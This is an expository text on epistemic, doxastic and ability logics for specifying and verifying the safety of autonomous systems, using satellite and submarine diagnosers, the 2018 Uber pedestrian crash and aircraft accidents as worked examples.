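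A diagnoser needs memory to know whether some conditions hold. In the example with two sensors, battery 1 sometimes goes out of use while it is charged, and if its level then falls, it must be leaking. A diagnoser without memory would miss the leak because it could not recall that the battery was charged. Other conditions cannot be known even with perfect recall. The device shows only whether its two sensors disagree, so if at most one sensor can be faulty, the diagnoser never knows which one it is.

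### A satellite and a submarine

Bozzano and colleagues construct a diagnoser that tracks the set of states the system could be in. Each observation rules out some states and replaces the rest with the states that can follow them. The alarm for β is on whenever β is true in every state in the set, which is the definition of K β. Before launch, the synthesis program works through all the sets that can arise, so the diagnoser on board only has to move from one set to the next. Bozzano and colleagues prove that the resulting diagnoser is correct and maximal.

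Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter in a project for the European Space Agency. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables, which allow about 10^27 combinations of values. The synthesised diagnoser had only 754 states, and a model checker confirmed that it was correct. Most of the faults were not diagnosable in every run, so without trace diagnosability the engineers could not have specified useful alarms for them. A second project took account of how long faults take to propagate and dealt with the danger that the spacecraft loses control of its orientation. It covered three faults in each of two redundant inertial units, and its diagnoser had 2,413 states. Both projects used finite delay, so they show that engineers can generate correct alarms for a realistic system, but not that the alarms will sound by a deadline.

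The underwater vehicle Autosub6000 surveys the sea floor at depths of several thousand metres. It has travelled 30 km under an Antarctic ice shelf, out of contact with its ship and beyond rescue if something went wrong. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues checked whether its components would know about their own faults. They translated an engineering model of the vehicle into 27 agents, including its environment and a human observer on the ship. With the vehicle's engineers, they chose 13 faults, which a compiler inserted into the model, and wrote 85 specifications. The resulting model had about 4.7 × 10^10 reachable states, and the model checker checked all the specifications in just under two hours.

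One specification concerns a state in which the mission controller ends the mission. Whenever the controller reaches this state, it should know that the power is low or that one of four obstacle-avoidance failures has occurred, without knowing which. With p₁ to p₅ for the five faults, the formula has the form

□(mission ending → K(p₁ ∨ … ∨ p₅) ∧ ¬K p₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬K p₅).

It is true in the model. The controller is in the same situation as the car that knows a person is in the left or right lane. The controller knows enough to end the mission, but an engineer who wanted a different response to low power would have to give it more information.

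Other specifications require knowledge to pass from one component to another. When the forward echosounder knows there is an object in the vehicle's path, the components that plan, time and measure the avoidance manoeuvre must eventually know that there is something to avoid. These specifications are also true, which rules out a fault that a check of the echosounder alone would miss, in which one part of the vehicle has the information but the part that steers never gets it.

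The study's formulas for diagnosability follow a pattern that two of its authors published in 2009. The pattern requires that on every run, once a fault has occurred, a given component eventually knows that the fault has occurred. This matches the formula for finite delay, except that K depends on the component's current local state instead of everything it has observed. Ezekiel and Lomuscio, in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, add an algorithm that finds the smallest group of faults to which each component can narrow the cause. For example, a network component may need to identify one severe fault before it bypasses a workstation, but it can resend a message once it knows that one of several brief faults has occurred.

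The bugs that Ezekiel and colleagues found were oversights in their own model, which they corrected. The results they describe are reassuring about the submarine, and they report no new fault in its design. As with the satellite, the diagnosis formulas set no time limit.

### Detecting, classifying and reacting

A person's life can depend on when a car recognises a hazard. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the system registered.

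| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
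| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alert to the operator, gradual slowdown planned |

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when it was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact.

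The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The prediction software then treated an object that had been crossing the road for seconds as if it had just appeared and was standing still. What the car knew depends on the choice of local state. If K assumes perfect recall, the car may have known that something was moving towards its lane, because its sensors had recorded the movement. If K depends on the information the program could use when it chose an action, the car did not know this. An engineer who assumed perfect recall when checking this system could have found the hazard diagnosable and missed the fault.

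The system's reaction was a separate failure. When it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this pause because its engineers did not trust the alarm to be correct and worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the system was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, and it was too late for that. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

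The design relied on the operator to step in, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

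Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because Uber made these changes together, the simulation doesn't show how much each one mattered. A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, suggests that the car's reaction mattered a great deal. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have started only 1.4 seconds before impact, 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

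A safety requirement for a car therefore needs a formula for each stage. "Whenever a person is ahead, the car knows within d steps that something is ahead" would have been true in Tempe for a small d. The same formula with "knows within d steps that a person is ahead" would have been false, and so would "whenever the car knows that a collision is imminent, it brakes at once".

### Knowing what one has not worked out

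Diagnosability is defined with the knowledge operator K, so it idealises the agent as logically omniscient. A proof that a hazard is diagnosable shows only that the agent has enough evidence to recognise it, and a real program might need a week to draw that conclusion.

The idealisation does not undermine negative results, because if an agent that draws every conclusion cannot know that the person is in the left lane, no real program can. Positive results also require that a real program can reach the conclusions. For the satellite, the synthesis program does the reasoning in advance and leaves the diagnoser with a table of 754 states. Where it works, this is the most convincing reply to the objection. But it needs a finite model small enough to work through, and nobody has such a model of everything a car's cameras might record on a city street.

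Another reply is to change the definition of knowledge. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Later work on this approach calls K φ implicit knowledge, and the agent explicitly knows φ if K φ is true and the agent is aware of φ. A modeller has to guess what a person is aware of, but an engineer can often find out what a machine is aware of by inspecting its software. Uber's prediction software did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it was not aware of "this person intends to cross here", whatever its sensors recorded.

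Requiring awareness for explicit knowledge rules out some unwanted conclusions but not others. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, object that it places no restriction on reasoning within the agent's implicit knowledge. Suppose a car's information implies that a person is crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the lane ahead will soon be blocked if someone is doing so. Implicit knowledge is closed under logical consequence, so the car implicitly knows that the lane will be blocked. If its software has the concept of a blocked lane, the car also knows this explicitly, even if the software lacks the concept of a person crossing away from a crosswalk and the conclusion can't be derived without it. Kubono and Tojo instead make the situations an agent can tell apart depend on what it is aware of.

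Awareness also leaves out computing time. Software may have the concept of a crossing pedestrian and still take too long to apply it. Algorithmic knowledge gives the agent an algorithm that takes the local state and a formula and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent knows φ algorithmically if the algorithm returns "yes". If the algorithm is sound, this happens only when K φ is true. An engineer can add a time limit and require a "yes" within half a second of a person appearing in clear weather. This requirement is closer to what a car needs than K alone, but the engineer must now analyse or test a particular algorithm, and the result no longer holds for every possible program with the same sensors.

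### Hazards missing from the model

If the modeller of the crossing forgets to include people, "there is nobody ahead" is true in every situation, so the modelled car always knows that nobody is ahead. Checking for diagnosability won't expose the mistake. The formula □(β → X^d K Y^d β) only constrains moments when β is true. If β is "there is a person ahead", this model has no such moments, so the formula is true and a model checker would report that β is diagnosable.

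Engineers can catch this error by checking that each alarm sounds in at least one run and is not always on, as Bozzano and colleagues recommend. For example, if a model allows only one fault at a time, an alarm that depends on two faults will never sound, and the check will reveal this. The check works only for hazards that somebody has thought of and given an alarm.

A possibility left out of the model can also invalidate alarms for other hazards. If plastic bags can blow across the crossing and the sensor reads "something ahead" for them too, the alarm for a person is no longer correct, even though it passed every test in the model without bags.

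Some gaps are avoidable. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although the company had encountered this hazard. Its test vehicles had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, its operators reported that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and its training prepared operators for them. The NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated the risk.

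Other gaps are harder to avoid. *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, by Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, points out that designers make a machine autonomous because they cannot foresee every situation it will meet. For the same reason, they cannot list every hazard in advance. The paper proposes giving the machine broad safety principles, such as "plastic close to a heat source is dangerous", and letting it apply them to the situations it predicts. A household robot could then avoid putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove even if nobody had listed that accident. The principles are deliberately too cautious at first, and the machine may refine them as it gains experience, for example under supervision.

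Broad conditions can help a car in the same way. An alarm for "something is moving into my lane" covers pedestrians, bicycles and objects that the software cannot classify, provided the software keeps their earlier positions. But a machine can apply a broad principle only if its model includes the terms the principle uses. A robot that cannot tell plastic from metal will not recognise the danger on the stove. Ertle and colleagues accept that the completeness of such safety knowledge remains a key problem. Learning also adds verification work, because when the machine changes its rules, engineers have to recheck whatever they had proved about the old ones.

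## When the agent's picture of the world is false

A machine can be wrong about the road because its designers forgot a hazard, and it can also be wrong because a sensor has broken. An engineer writing a safety rule for it has to decide whether the rule should be about the road or about what the machine believes about the road. The rule could be that a car never keeps to an occupied lane, or that it never keeps to a lane it believes to be occupied. For the left lane, these rules are

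□(keep left → left lane empty)

□(keep left → ¬B(left lane occupied)).

The rule about belief is too weak as it stands. In fog the car considers E, L and R possible, so it does not believe that the left lane is occupied, and the rule allows it to keep left. A better rule requires a positive belief:

□(keep left → B(left lane empty)).

Beliefs are consistent, so a car that believes the lane is empty does not also believe it is occupied. Any car that follows this stronger rule therefore follows the weaker one too. From here on, "the belief rule" means the stronger rule, and "the factual rule" means the rule about the road.

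Suppose the sensor in the crossing example has a fault its designers did not foresee. In clear weather, it occasionally reads "nothing ahead" when someone is there. The car treats this reading as it always has and considers only the empty road possible. A person is standing in the left lane when the fault occurs, and the car, still far away, keeps left. It believes the lane is empty, so it follows the belief rule, but it breaks the factual rule and hits the person.

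Conversely, if the sensor reads "something ahead" and the car keeps left anyway, it may miss the person by luck, because they are in the right lane. The table compares three trips in clear weather on which a far car keeps left.

| Person | Reading | Result | Factual rule | Belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | nothing ahead | no hit | followed | followed |
| in left lane | nothing ahead (fault) | hit | broken | followed |
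| in right lane | something ahead | no hit | followed | broken |

People on the road care about the factual rule. But by the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, a car whose only sensor can fail silently would have to brake at every crossing to be sure of following that rule. The belief rule doesn't require the car to brake every time, but it gives no protection if the sensor fails.

### Checking the decision-maker

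Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that the most important thing to verify is that an autonomous system never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In general terms, they replace □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad.

Their practical reason is that nobody has an exact model of the world, and a proof about an inexact one rests on assumptions that are often hidden in the model's code. A decision-making program is also easier to check exhaustively, because it works with simple facts such as "the distance is safe" and rarely with exact sensor values.

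Fisher, Dennis and Webster's other reason for the belief rule is that it separates bad choices from bad information. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), they call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger only because its beliefs were not accurate enough. They would judge it as we judge people, whose behaviour we consider safe if they took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they thought possible.

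The crash in Tempe involved both kinds of failure. For most of the approach, continuing to drive was consistent with what Uber's system believed about the woman's path. Once the system recognised the emergency, it still suppressed braking. Checking the decision-making software against a belief rule before the car drove could have exposed the suppressed braking without any model of radar or pedestrians, but it would not have exposed the bad predictions.

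The method suits systems that keep their high-level decisions in a separate program. Other software reduces the sensor measurements to simple statements, which the program adds to a list of beliefs. The program also has goals and plans, and it may use a plan only when the list contains the beliefs that plan requires. B φ is true if the program can derive φ from its list. Unlike the definition used so far, this one avoids logical omniscience, because it counts only the inferences that the program can make.

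The model checker runs the actual program instead of a model of it. When the program acts, the checker generates the combinations of statements the sensors could deliver next and follows each one. Some combinations are odd, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, but a broken sensor might report that. A property that passes the check holds whichever of these combinations the sensors deliver.

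One of their case studies is a cruise control for motorways. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars avoid collisions if each car may accelerate freely only at a safe distance from the car in front, and must otherwise brake or remain stationary. The safe distance allows for the front car braking as hard as it can while the car behind reacts late and brakes gently. Dennis and colleagues wrote a driving program with goals of its own. It tries to reach the speed limit, and in a version with several lanes it returns to the left lane after overtaking, as the UK Highway Code requires. They then checked that the program never lets these goals override its safety conditions:

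□(accelerate → B(safe distance))

□(change right → B(safe on right)) ∧ □(change left → B(safe on left)).

Both properties hold, but the first covers only part of what Loos and colleagues require. A car that is too close and holds its speed satisfies the formula, although it should be braking. The program contains a plan to brake when the distance stops being safe, but an engineer would need another formula to check that the car always brakes in that case.

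The method has also found faults that testing missed. Dennis and colleagues developed a program for flying satellites in formation and tested it in simulation and on physical test models. The model checker then found cases in which information changed too quickly for the program's plans. For example, news of a broken thruster could arrive after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, or a thruster could fail again after a successful repair. The developers added plans for these cases.

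Such checks can be slow. One without thruster failures covered 33 states and took ten seconds, but one that allowed all three thrusters to fail covered 16,609 states and took more than an hour. For another property, Dennis and colleagues could include failures of only one thruster.

### Moving the risk into perception

An engineer can prove that a car satisfies the belief rule even if its camera is broken. She can also prove it for a car whose software treats the unusable reading in fog as "nothing ahead", because that car believes the road is empty whenever it cannot see. The more readily the perception software classifies a lane as empty, the easier the rule is to satisfy. The main objection to belief-based requirements is that they move the risk out of the part that engineers check and into perception.

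Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees concern a system's decisions and not its effects on the world. Their reply is that engineers should state what perception must deliver as separate assumptions, and then combine these with the checked property in an ordinary proof. They illustrate this with a robot that searches for a survivor in a collapsed building, modelled as a grid of nine squares. The model checker establishes, without assuming that the sensors work, that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The proof then adds three assumptions:

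- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the same square as the human.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believed it saw the human. It would eventually believe it had visited every square, including the human's. Since its beliefs about its own position are correct, it would have been in that square, and its sensors would have made it believe it saw the human. This contradicts the assumption, so the robot finds the human. If the human can move, the proof fails, because the human might always be somewhere else when the robot arrives.

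For the car at the crossing, the corresponding assumption is

□(B(left lane empty) → left lane empty).

Together with the belief rule, this assumption implies the factual rule. The assumption needs to cover only occupied lanes, because a car that wrongly believes an empty lane is occupied only stops unnecessarily. The sensor fault makes the assumption false, but an engineer who has written it down at least knows what to test.

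The reply shows where the risk is, but does not reduce it. Dennis and colleagues think it highly probable that nobody can guarantee correct sensor data. They hope to replace the absolute assumptions with probabilistic ones, such as that the data are correct 98% of the time. When software has learned from examples to recognise people, it is hard even to state the conditions under which it is reliable.

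### What an unsafe action reveals about a pilot

Accident investigators work in the other direction. They know that somebody's action was unsafe and want to find out which information the person lacked. Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, developed Dynamic Agent Safety Logic for this purpose. In this logic every action has one condition that makes it possible and another, usually stricter, that makes it safe. The central axiom is that pilots do only what they believe to be safe:

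pilot does a → B(the safety condition of a holds).

Dennis and colleagues check whether a program satisfies a rule of this form, whereas Ahrenbach assumes that people do. Ahrenbach's logic keeps the truth law for knowledge and the usual laws for belief, including consistency. Two more axioms are that people believe whatever they know (K φ → B φ) and that people who believe something believe they know it (B φ → B K φ).

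Copa Airlines flight 201 left Panama City for Cali in June 1992. Because of faulty wiring, the captain's attitude indicator, which shows how far the plane is tilted, wrongly showed a bank to the left. He rolled the plane 80 degrees to the right, and it went into a steep dive and crashed, killing everyone on board. A backup indicator was working correctly. Investigators believe the captain meant to switch his display to the backup's readings, but his training was out of date, and the switch he used sent his own faulty readings to the co-pilot's display.

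Ahrenbach takes the safety condition for a hard roll to the right to be that the backup indicator also shows a bank to the left. Call this φ. It was false, and the rest follows in four steps:

1. The captain rolled hard right, so he believed φ.
2. φ was false, so he did not know φ.
3. He believed φ, so he believed that he knew φ.
4. His beliefs were consistent, so he did not believe that he did not know φ. Since people believe what they know, he did not know it either.

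In symbols, the conclusion is ¬K φ ∧ ¬K ¬K φ, which means that the captain did not know φ and did not know that he did not know it.

This contradicts negative introspection, which holds for any machine whose knowledge depends on its local state. Ahrenbach has to drop that law to allow false beliefs. Otherwise the captain would have known, and therefore believed, that he did not know φ, while also believing that he did. Negative introspection holds for the car with the faulty sensor, so step 3 fails instead. The car believes the lane is empty, but it does not believe it knows this. Ahrenbach's inference therefore applies to pilots, as the logic describes them, but not automatically to machines.

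Ahrenbach proved a general version of the result in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and applied it to Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. According to *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, the flight's only mechanical problem was a temporary malfunction of the speed sensors. The airspeed indicators disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without some of its protections against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach concludes that he must have believed the protections were still working.

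That conclusion is plausible, but the same reasoning yields a less plausible one. Ahrenbach's safety condition for pulling the nose up also requires all three airspeed readings to show cruising speed. The reasoning therefore implies that the pilot believed they did, even though the autopilot had just handed him the plane because the readings disagreed. If an analyst makes a safety condition too strict, the logic implies that the pilot had beliefs he may never have had. The central axiom can also be false, because a frightened pilot may act without any belief about safety, or choose between two actions he believes are both dangerous.

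Ahrenbach also turns the analysis into requirements for a cockpit. Under the stronger requirement, the pilot must know whenever an action's safety condition is false. Under the weaker one, the pilot must know in such cases that he does not know the condition is true. When a car is far away in fog and a person is in the left lane, the car meets the weaker requirement for keeping left but not the stronger one. Ahrenbach proposed a monitor that would compare the pilot's inputs with the state of the aircraft. When an input was unsafe, the monitor would dim the less important displays until the pilot corrected it, since another alarm might only add to the pilot's overload.

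### Belief and continuous motion

A vehicle's belief about its position is rarely exactly right. Whether the error matters depends on how far the vehicle travels before it next checks its position. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) combines belief and motion in one logic. It adds a belief operator and a learning operator to differential dynamic logic, which engineers use to prove properties of programs that control moving objects. Learning changes what an agent considers possible but not the physical world.

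Their example is an airplane that must stay above the ground. Let *alt* be its true altitude in thousands of feet and *alt_p* the altitude the pilot perceives. The pilot repeats three steps:

1. Read the altimeter, which may show too high an altitude, but by less than ε. The pilot thus comes to believe that alt_p − alt < ε.
2. Descend at 1,000 feet per second if B(alt_p − T − ε > 0). If the pilot considers it possible that alt_p − T − ε ≤ 0, climb at the same speed instead.
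3. Fly for less than T seconds before reading the altimeter again.

Martins and colleagues prove that if the plane starts above the ground, it stays above the ground however often the pilot repeats these steps. Climbing is safe. The pilot descends only if they believe that alt_p > T + ε, and from the altimeter they believe that alt > alt_p − ε. Together these beliefs imply B(alt > T). In this logic, the situations a pilot considers possible can differ in the perceived altitude but all share the true one, so believing a claim about only the true altitude is equivalent to the claim being true. Hence alt > T. The plane descends by less than T thousand feet in less than T seconds, so it cannot reach the ground.

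The proof derives a fact about the plane from the pilot's beliefs and one assumption about the altimeter. The assumption limits errors in only one direction, which is all the proof needs. Taken literally, however, it lets the pilot consider arbitrarily low altitudes possible, so the condition for descending is never true. The plane then stays safe by always climbing, like the car that brakes at every crossing. Martins and colleagues give a better bound earlier in the paper, under which the perceived and true altitudes differ by at most ε in either direction. The same proof works with that bound, and the plane can descend.

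For example, suppose T is one second and ε is 200 feet. At a true altitude of 1,500 feet, the pilot considers altitudes from 1,300 to 1,700 feet possible. All of them exceed the required 1,200 feet, so the pilot may descend, and the plane will still be more than 500 feet up at the next reading. At a true altitude of 1,300 feet, the pilot considers 1,100 feet possible and has to climb.

Martins and colleagues admit that an engineer could model such a simple example without a belief operator, by treating the perceived altitude as an ordinary variable. The operator becomes more useful when a controller has several levels of caution. A pilot might descend quickly if they are sure that the plane is well above its cruising altitude, and gently if they only consider this possible. Without a belief operator, the engineer has to work out whether to add or subtract ε in each condition, and can easily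 make a mistake.

The proof covers measurement errors of limited size. It does not help with the faulty sensor at the crossing, which reports an empty road when a person is there.

### Which beliefs have to be right

In the airplane example, the pilot can be wrong about the altitude by up to ε without causing harm, and other beliefs can be completely wrong without causing harm. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* gives a test for which information matters. A combination of built-in knowledge, observations and possible beliefs is relevant if it lets the system achieve its goals as well as full information would, and if removing any part of it would make the system do worse. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing needs to recognise that people want to cross, but it does not need to know the colour of their shirts. The number of people matters only if saving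 time is also one of the car's goals, because a large group might make a detour worthwhile.

The paper's main example has two cars approaching each other. One of them wants to turn across the other's path, but avoiding a collision is more important to it. It should turn if the other car is fast, because a fast car will have passed in time, and drive straight on if the other car is slow. It cannot observe the type of car directly, but fast cars are red and slow cars are blue. Its colour sensor sometimes swaps the two colours, with different results depending on what else the car believes:

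| Colour sensor | Belief about colours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| wrong at a distance, right when close | red is fast, blue is slow | corrects its mistake before the turn |
| always wrong | red is slow, blue is fast | always acts correctly |
| always wrong | red is fast, blue is slow | cannot choose correctly from its beliefs |

In the second row, the car's two false beliefs cancel out, so it does as well as it would if it knew the truth. Correcting only its belief about what the colours mean puts it in the third row, where it does worse. An engineer therefore has to check whether the beliefs together lead to the right action, because she cannot tell which ones have to be right by examining them one at a time.

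The second car would still be a bad design. If a mechanic repaired its sensor, the car would mistake a slow blue car for a fast one and turn in front of it. The paper's test would reveal this danger only if the model of the world included the repair. Like a proof of diagnosability, a proof that some information is irrelevant holds only for the situations in the model.

One piece of information can also replace another. Suppose a car has to calculate its average acceleration and can measure time, speed and position, but its position readings are unreliable in rain. It can use time and speed, but time and position are not sufficient unless it also knows that it will not rain. Knowledge about the weather can therefore replace a sensor, as long as that knowledge is correct. For a finite model, an algorithm can decide whether a combination of information is relevant by removing parts of it and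 checking whether the system can still do equally well. The framework leaves out beliefs about other agents' beliefs, so it could not assess a car that slows down because it thinks a pedestrian has not noticed it.

If the only goal at the crossing is not to hit anyone, a car that is still far away and brakes for people needs to be right only when it believes the road is empty. If it believes a person is in the right lane when they are in the left, it brakes anyway and the mistake does no harm. When the car is near, it is too late to brake. If it makes the same mistake and keeps left to avoid the person, it will hit them, so it now also needs to be right about which lane the person is in.

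## What it means to be able, or unable, to bring something about

A car near the crossing believes a person is in the right lane, so it takes the left lane and hits them there. It still had a safe option, because it could have kept right. Logics of ability describe which options an agent has, regardless of what it knows or believes about them. Some safety requirements state that an agent must be able to do something, such as stop. Others state that it must be unable to do something, as when a developer promises that a system cannot cause harm. That promise is harder to interpret because "cannot" has at least four meanings here, and three of them allow harm to happen.

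### Actions that guarantee an outcome

The simplest of these logics is Coalition Logic, which Marc Pauly developed around 2001. Its models list the actions each agent can take in each situation, and the situation that follows once every agent has chosen. A coalition is any group of agents considered as acting together. It may be a single agent, all of the agents (N) or none of them (∅). The rule for ability is

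s ⊨ ⟨C⟩φ if and only if C has a joint action in s such that, whatever the other agents do at the same time, φ is true in the next situation.

C needs a single action that works whatever the others do. Having a good response to each of their actions is not enough if C cannot see which one they are taking.

In the crossing example the person stands still, so the car's action determines the outcome. Suppose the car is far away and the person is in the left lane. Then ⟨car⟩¬hit is true, because the car could brake. But ⟨car⟩hit is also true, because the car could keep left. The two formulas don't conflict, since different actions make them true.

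Ability obeys fewer laws than knowledge. An agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. But an agent that can ensure φ → ψ and can ensure φ may be unable to ensure ψ, because the first two may require different actions. Suppose there is one person in each lane and the car is far enough away to brake in time. The car can ensure that if it drives on, it passes safely, because it can brake and then it doesn't drive on. It can also ensure that it drives on, by keeping left. It cannot ensure that it passes safely. So an engineer who has proved "the car can make sure that any overtaking is safe" and "the car can overtake" has not proved that the car can overtake safely. The inference works if φ → ψ holds whatever anyone does, because it then also holds when the agent takes the action that ensures φ.

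As Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, explains, Pauly found a complete set of laws for this operator. Besides ordinary logic, they are:

- Every coalition can ensure what is true in any case, and none can ensure a contradiction.
- If φ logically entails ψ, a coalition that can ensure φ can ensure ψ.
- If one coalition can ensure φ, another can ensure ψ, and they have no members in common, then together they can ensure φ ∧ ψ.
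- All the agents together can ensure φ, unless φ will be false whatever they do.

### Luck, cards and skill

An older and simpler view is that "can" expresses a kind of possibility. On this view, Jones can speak German if it is possible, given the relevant facts about him, for him to make himself understood in German. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 1*, the opening notes for a seminar on ability, quotes this example from von Wright's 1951 book and sets out Anthony Kenny's objections from the 1970s.

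Kenny's first objection concerns luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime. The hit must have been possible, since it happened, but the player still isn't able to hit the bullseye. Kenny was never sure how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right half the time, without being able to spell it. He thought that a single success proves an ability only if the task is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

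A defender of the possibility view can give up the law that whatever happens is possible in the relevant sense, as some logics of possibility do, but this doesn't answer Kenny's other main example. Given a face-down pack of cards, he could pick out a card that was either red or black, but he could not pick out a red card on request, or a black one. If ability were possibility, there would be a possible situation in which he picks a card that is red or black. The card in that situation has one colour, say red, so it is possible for him to pick a red card, and he would be able to do so after all. Every standard logic of possibility, however weak, allows this inference.

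Mark Brown's answer, in *On the logic of ability* (1988), was to keep possible situations but group them into clusters. A person can bring it about that A if A is true in every situation in some relevant cluster. Each cluster contains the different ways an action might turn out. The cluster for drawing a card includes red cards and black cards, so "red or black" is true throughout it but "red" is not. Brown also had a weaker operator for what a person might bring about, which requires A to be true in at least one situation in the cluster. The hopeless darts player might hit the bullseye, but cannot do so in the stronger sense. Coalition Logic has the same structure as Brown's stronger operator. Each of its clusters contains the outcomes that remain possible once C has chosen an action and the others have not.

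Whether Kenny can pick a red card depends on what the modeller counts as an action. If "draw a card" is a single action, he cannot. If "take the top card" and "take the second card" are separate actions, one of the available actions guarantees a red card, so ⟨Kenny⟩red is true even though he does not know which card to take.

Kenny had a further objection, which applies to Coalition Logic. The President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but nobody has the power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed, whereas Coalition Logic gives everybody that power. *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012) gives a less contrived case. Susan is a good shot and stands in front of Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger, so she can make the species extinct. If the species is extinct, all Tasmanian tigers other than Tim are dead. By the law about entailed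 outcomes, Susan can therefore ensure that they are dead, although she had nothing to do with their deaths.

The same thing can happen in an accident investigation. If a car is near the crossing and there is a person in each lane, the car will hit someone whether it brakes, keeps left or keeps right. ⟨car⟩hit is therefore true, but so is ⟨passenger⟩hit, even if the passenger is asleep on the back seat. An investigator who wants to know who could have made the difference needs the stricter formula ⟨a⟩φ ∧ ¬⟨∅⟩φ, which is true when a can ensure φ and φ was not going to happen anyway. This formula is false for the passenger, and also for Susan and the deaths of the other tigers.

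In another respect ⟨a⟩φ is stricter than everyday talk about skill, because it requires a guarantee. A good golfer is able to sink an easy putt but still misses one now and then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, without a racquet, has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball. A defender of strict definitions can say that when the golfer missed, he lacked the specific ability but kept the general one.

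The formula ⟨a⟩φ expresses specific ability because the logic evaluates it in one situation at a time. A car with good brakes has the general ability to stop for people, but it lacks the specific ability when it is too close to the crossing. To state a general ability, an engineer has to choose a range of situations and require ⟨a⟩φ in all of them. General inability also requires a range. A robot locked in a laboratory cannot hurt anyone outside, but it might be able to once somebody opens the door.

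### Ability over several steps

A car 200 metres from a person cannot hit them at the next moment, whatever it does, but it can drive towards them. Coalition Logic looks only one step ahead and misses this. Alternating-time Temporal Logic, or ATL, by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, replaces the single action with a strategy and adds a temporal operator:

- ⟨C⟩X φ: C can ensure that φ is true at the next moment. This is ⟨C⟩φ in Coalition Logic.
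- ⟨C⟩□ φ: C has a strategy that keeps φ true now and at every later moment.
- ⟨C⟩◇ φ: C has a strategy that makes φ true now or at some later moment.
- ⟨C⟩(φ U ψ): C has a strategy that makes ψ true now or later and keeps φ true until then.

ATL includes branching-time logic as a special case. ⟨∅⟩ means "on every path", because the empty coalition controls nothing, and ⟨N⟩ means "on some path", because all the agents together can pick any path. The requirement that a robot can always reach D therefore has two readings. The formula ⟨∅⟩□⟨N⟩◇D allows the robot to depend on another agent opening a door, while ⟨∅⟩□⟨robot⟩◇D requires the robot to be able to get there even if nobody helps.

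Jamroga's running example has two robots pushing a carriage around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 pushes it forwards and robot 2 pushes it backwards. If only one of them pushes, the carriage moves one position, and otherwise it stays where it is. Suppose it is at 0. Robot 1 cannot keep it there, because robot 2 may push when robot 1 waits and wait when robot 1 pushes. Robot 1 also cannot ensure that the carriage ever reaches position 1, because robot 2 might do the same as robot 1 every time, and the carriage would never move. But robot 1 can always keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting when it is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2, so that it only stays put or moves between those two positions. An agent with little control over where things end up may therefore still be able to avoid one bad state.

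The law behind this calculation is

⟨C⟩□ φ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨C⟩X ⟨C⟩□ φ.

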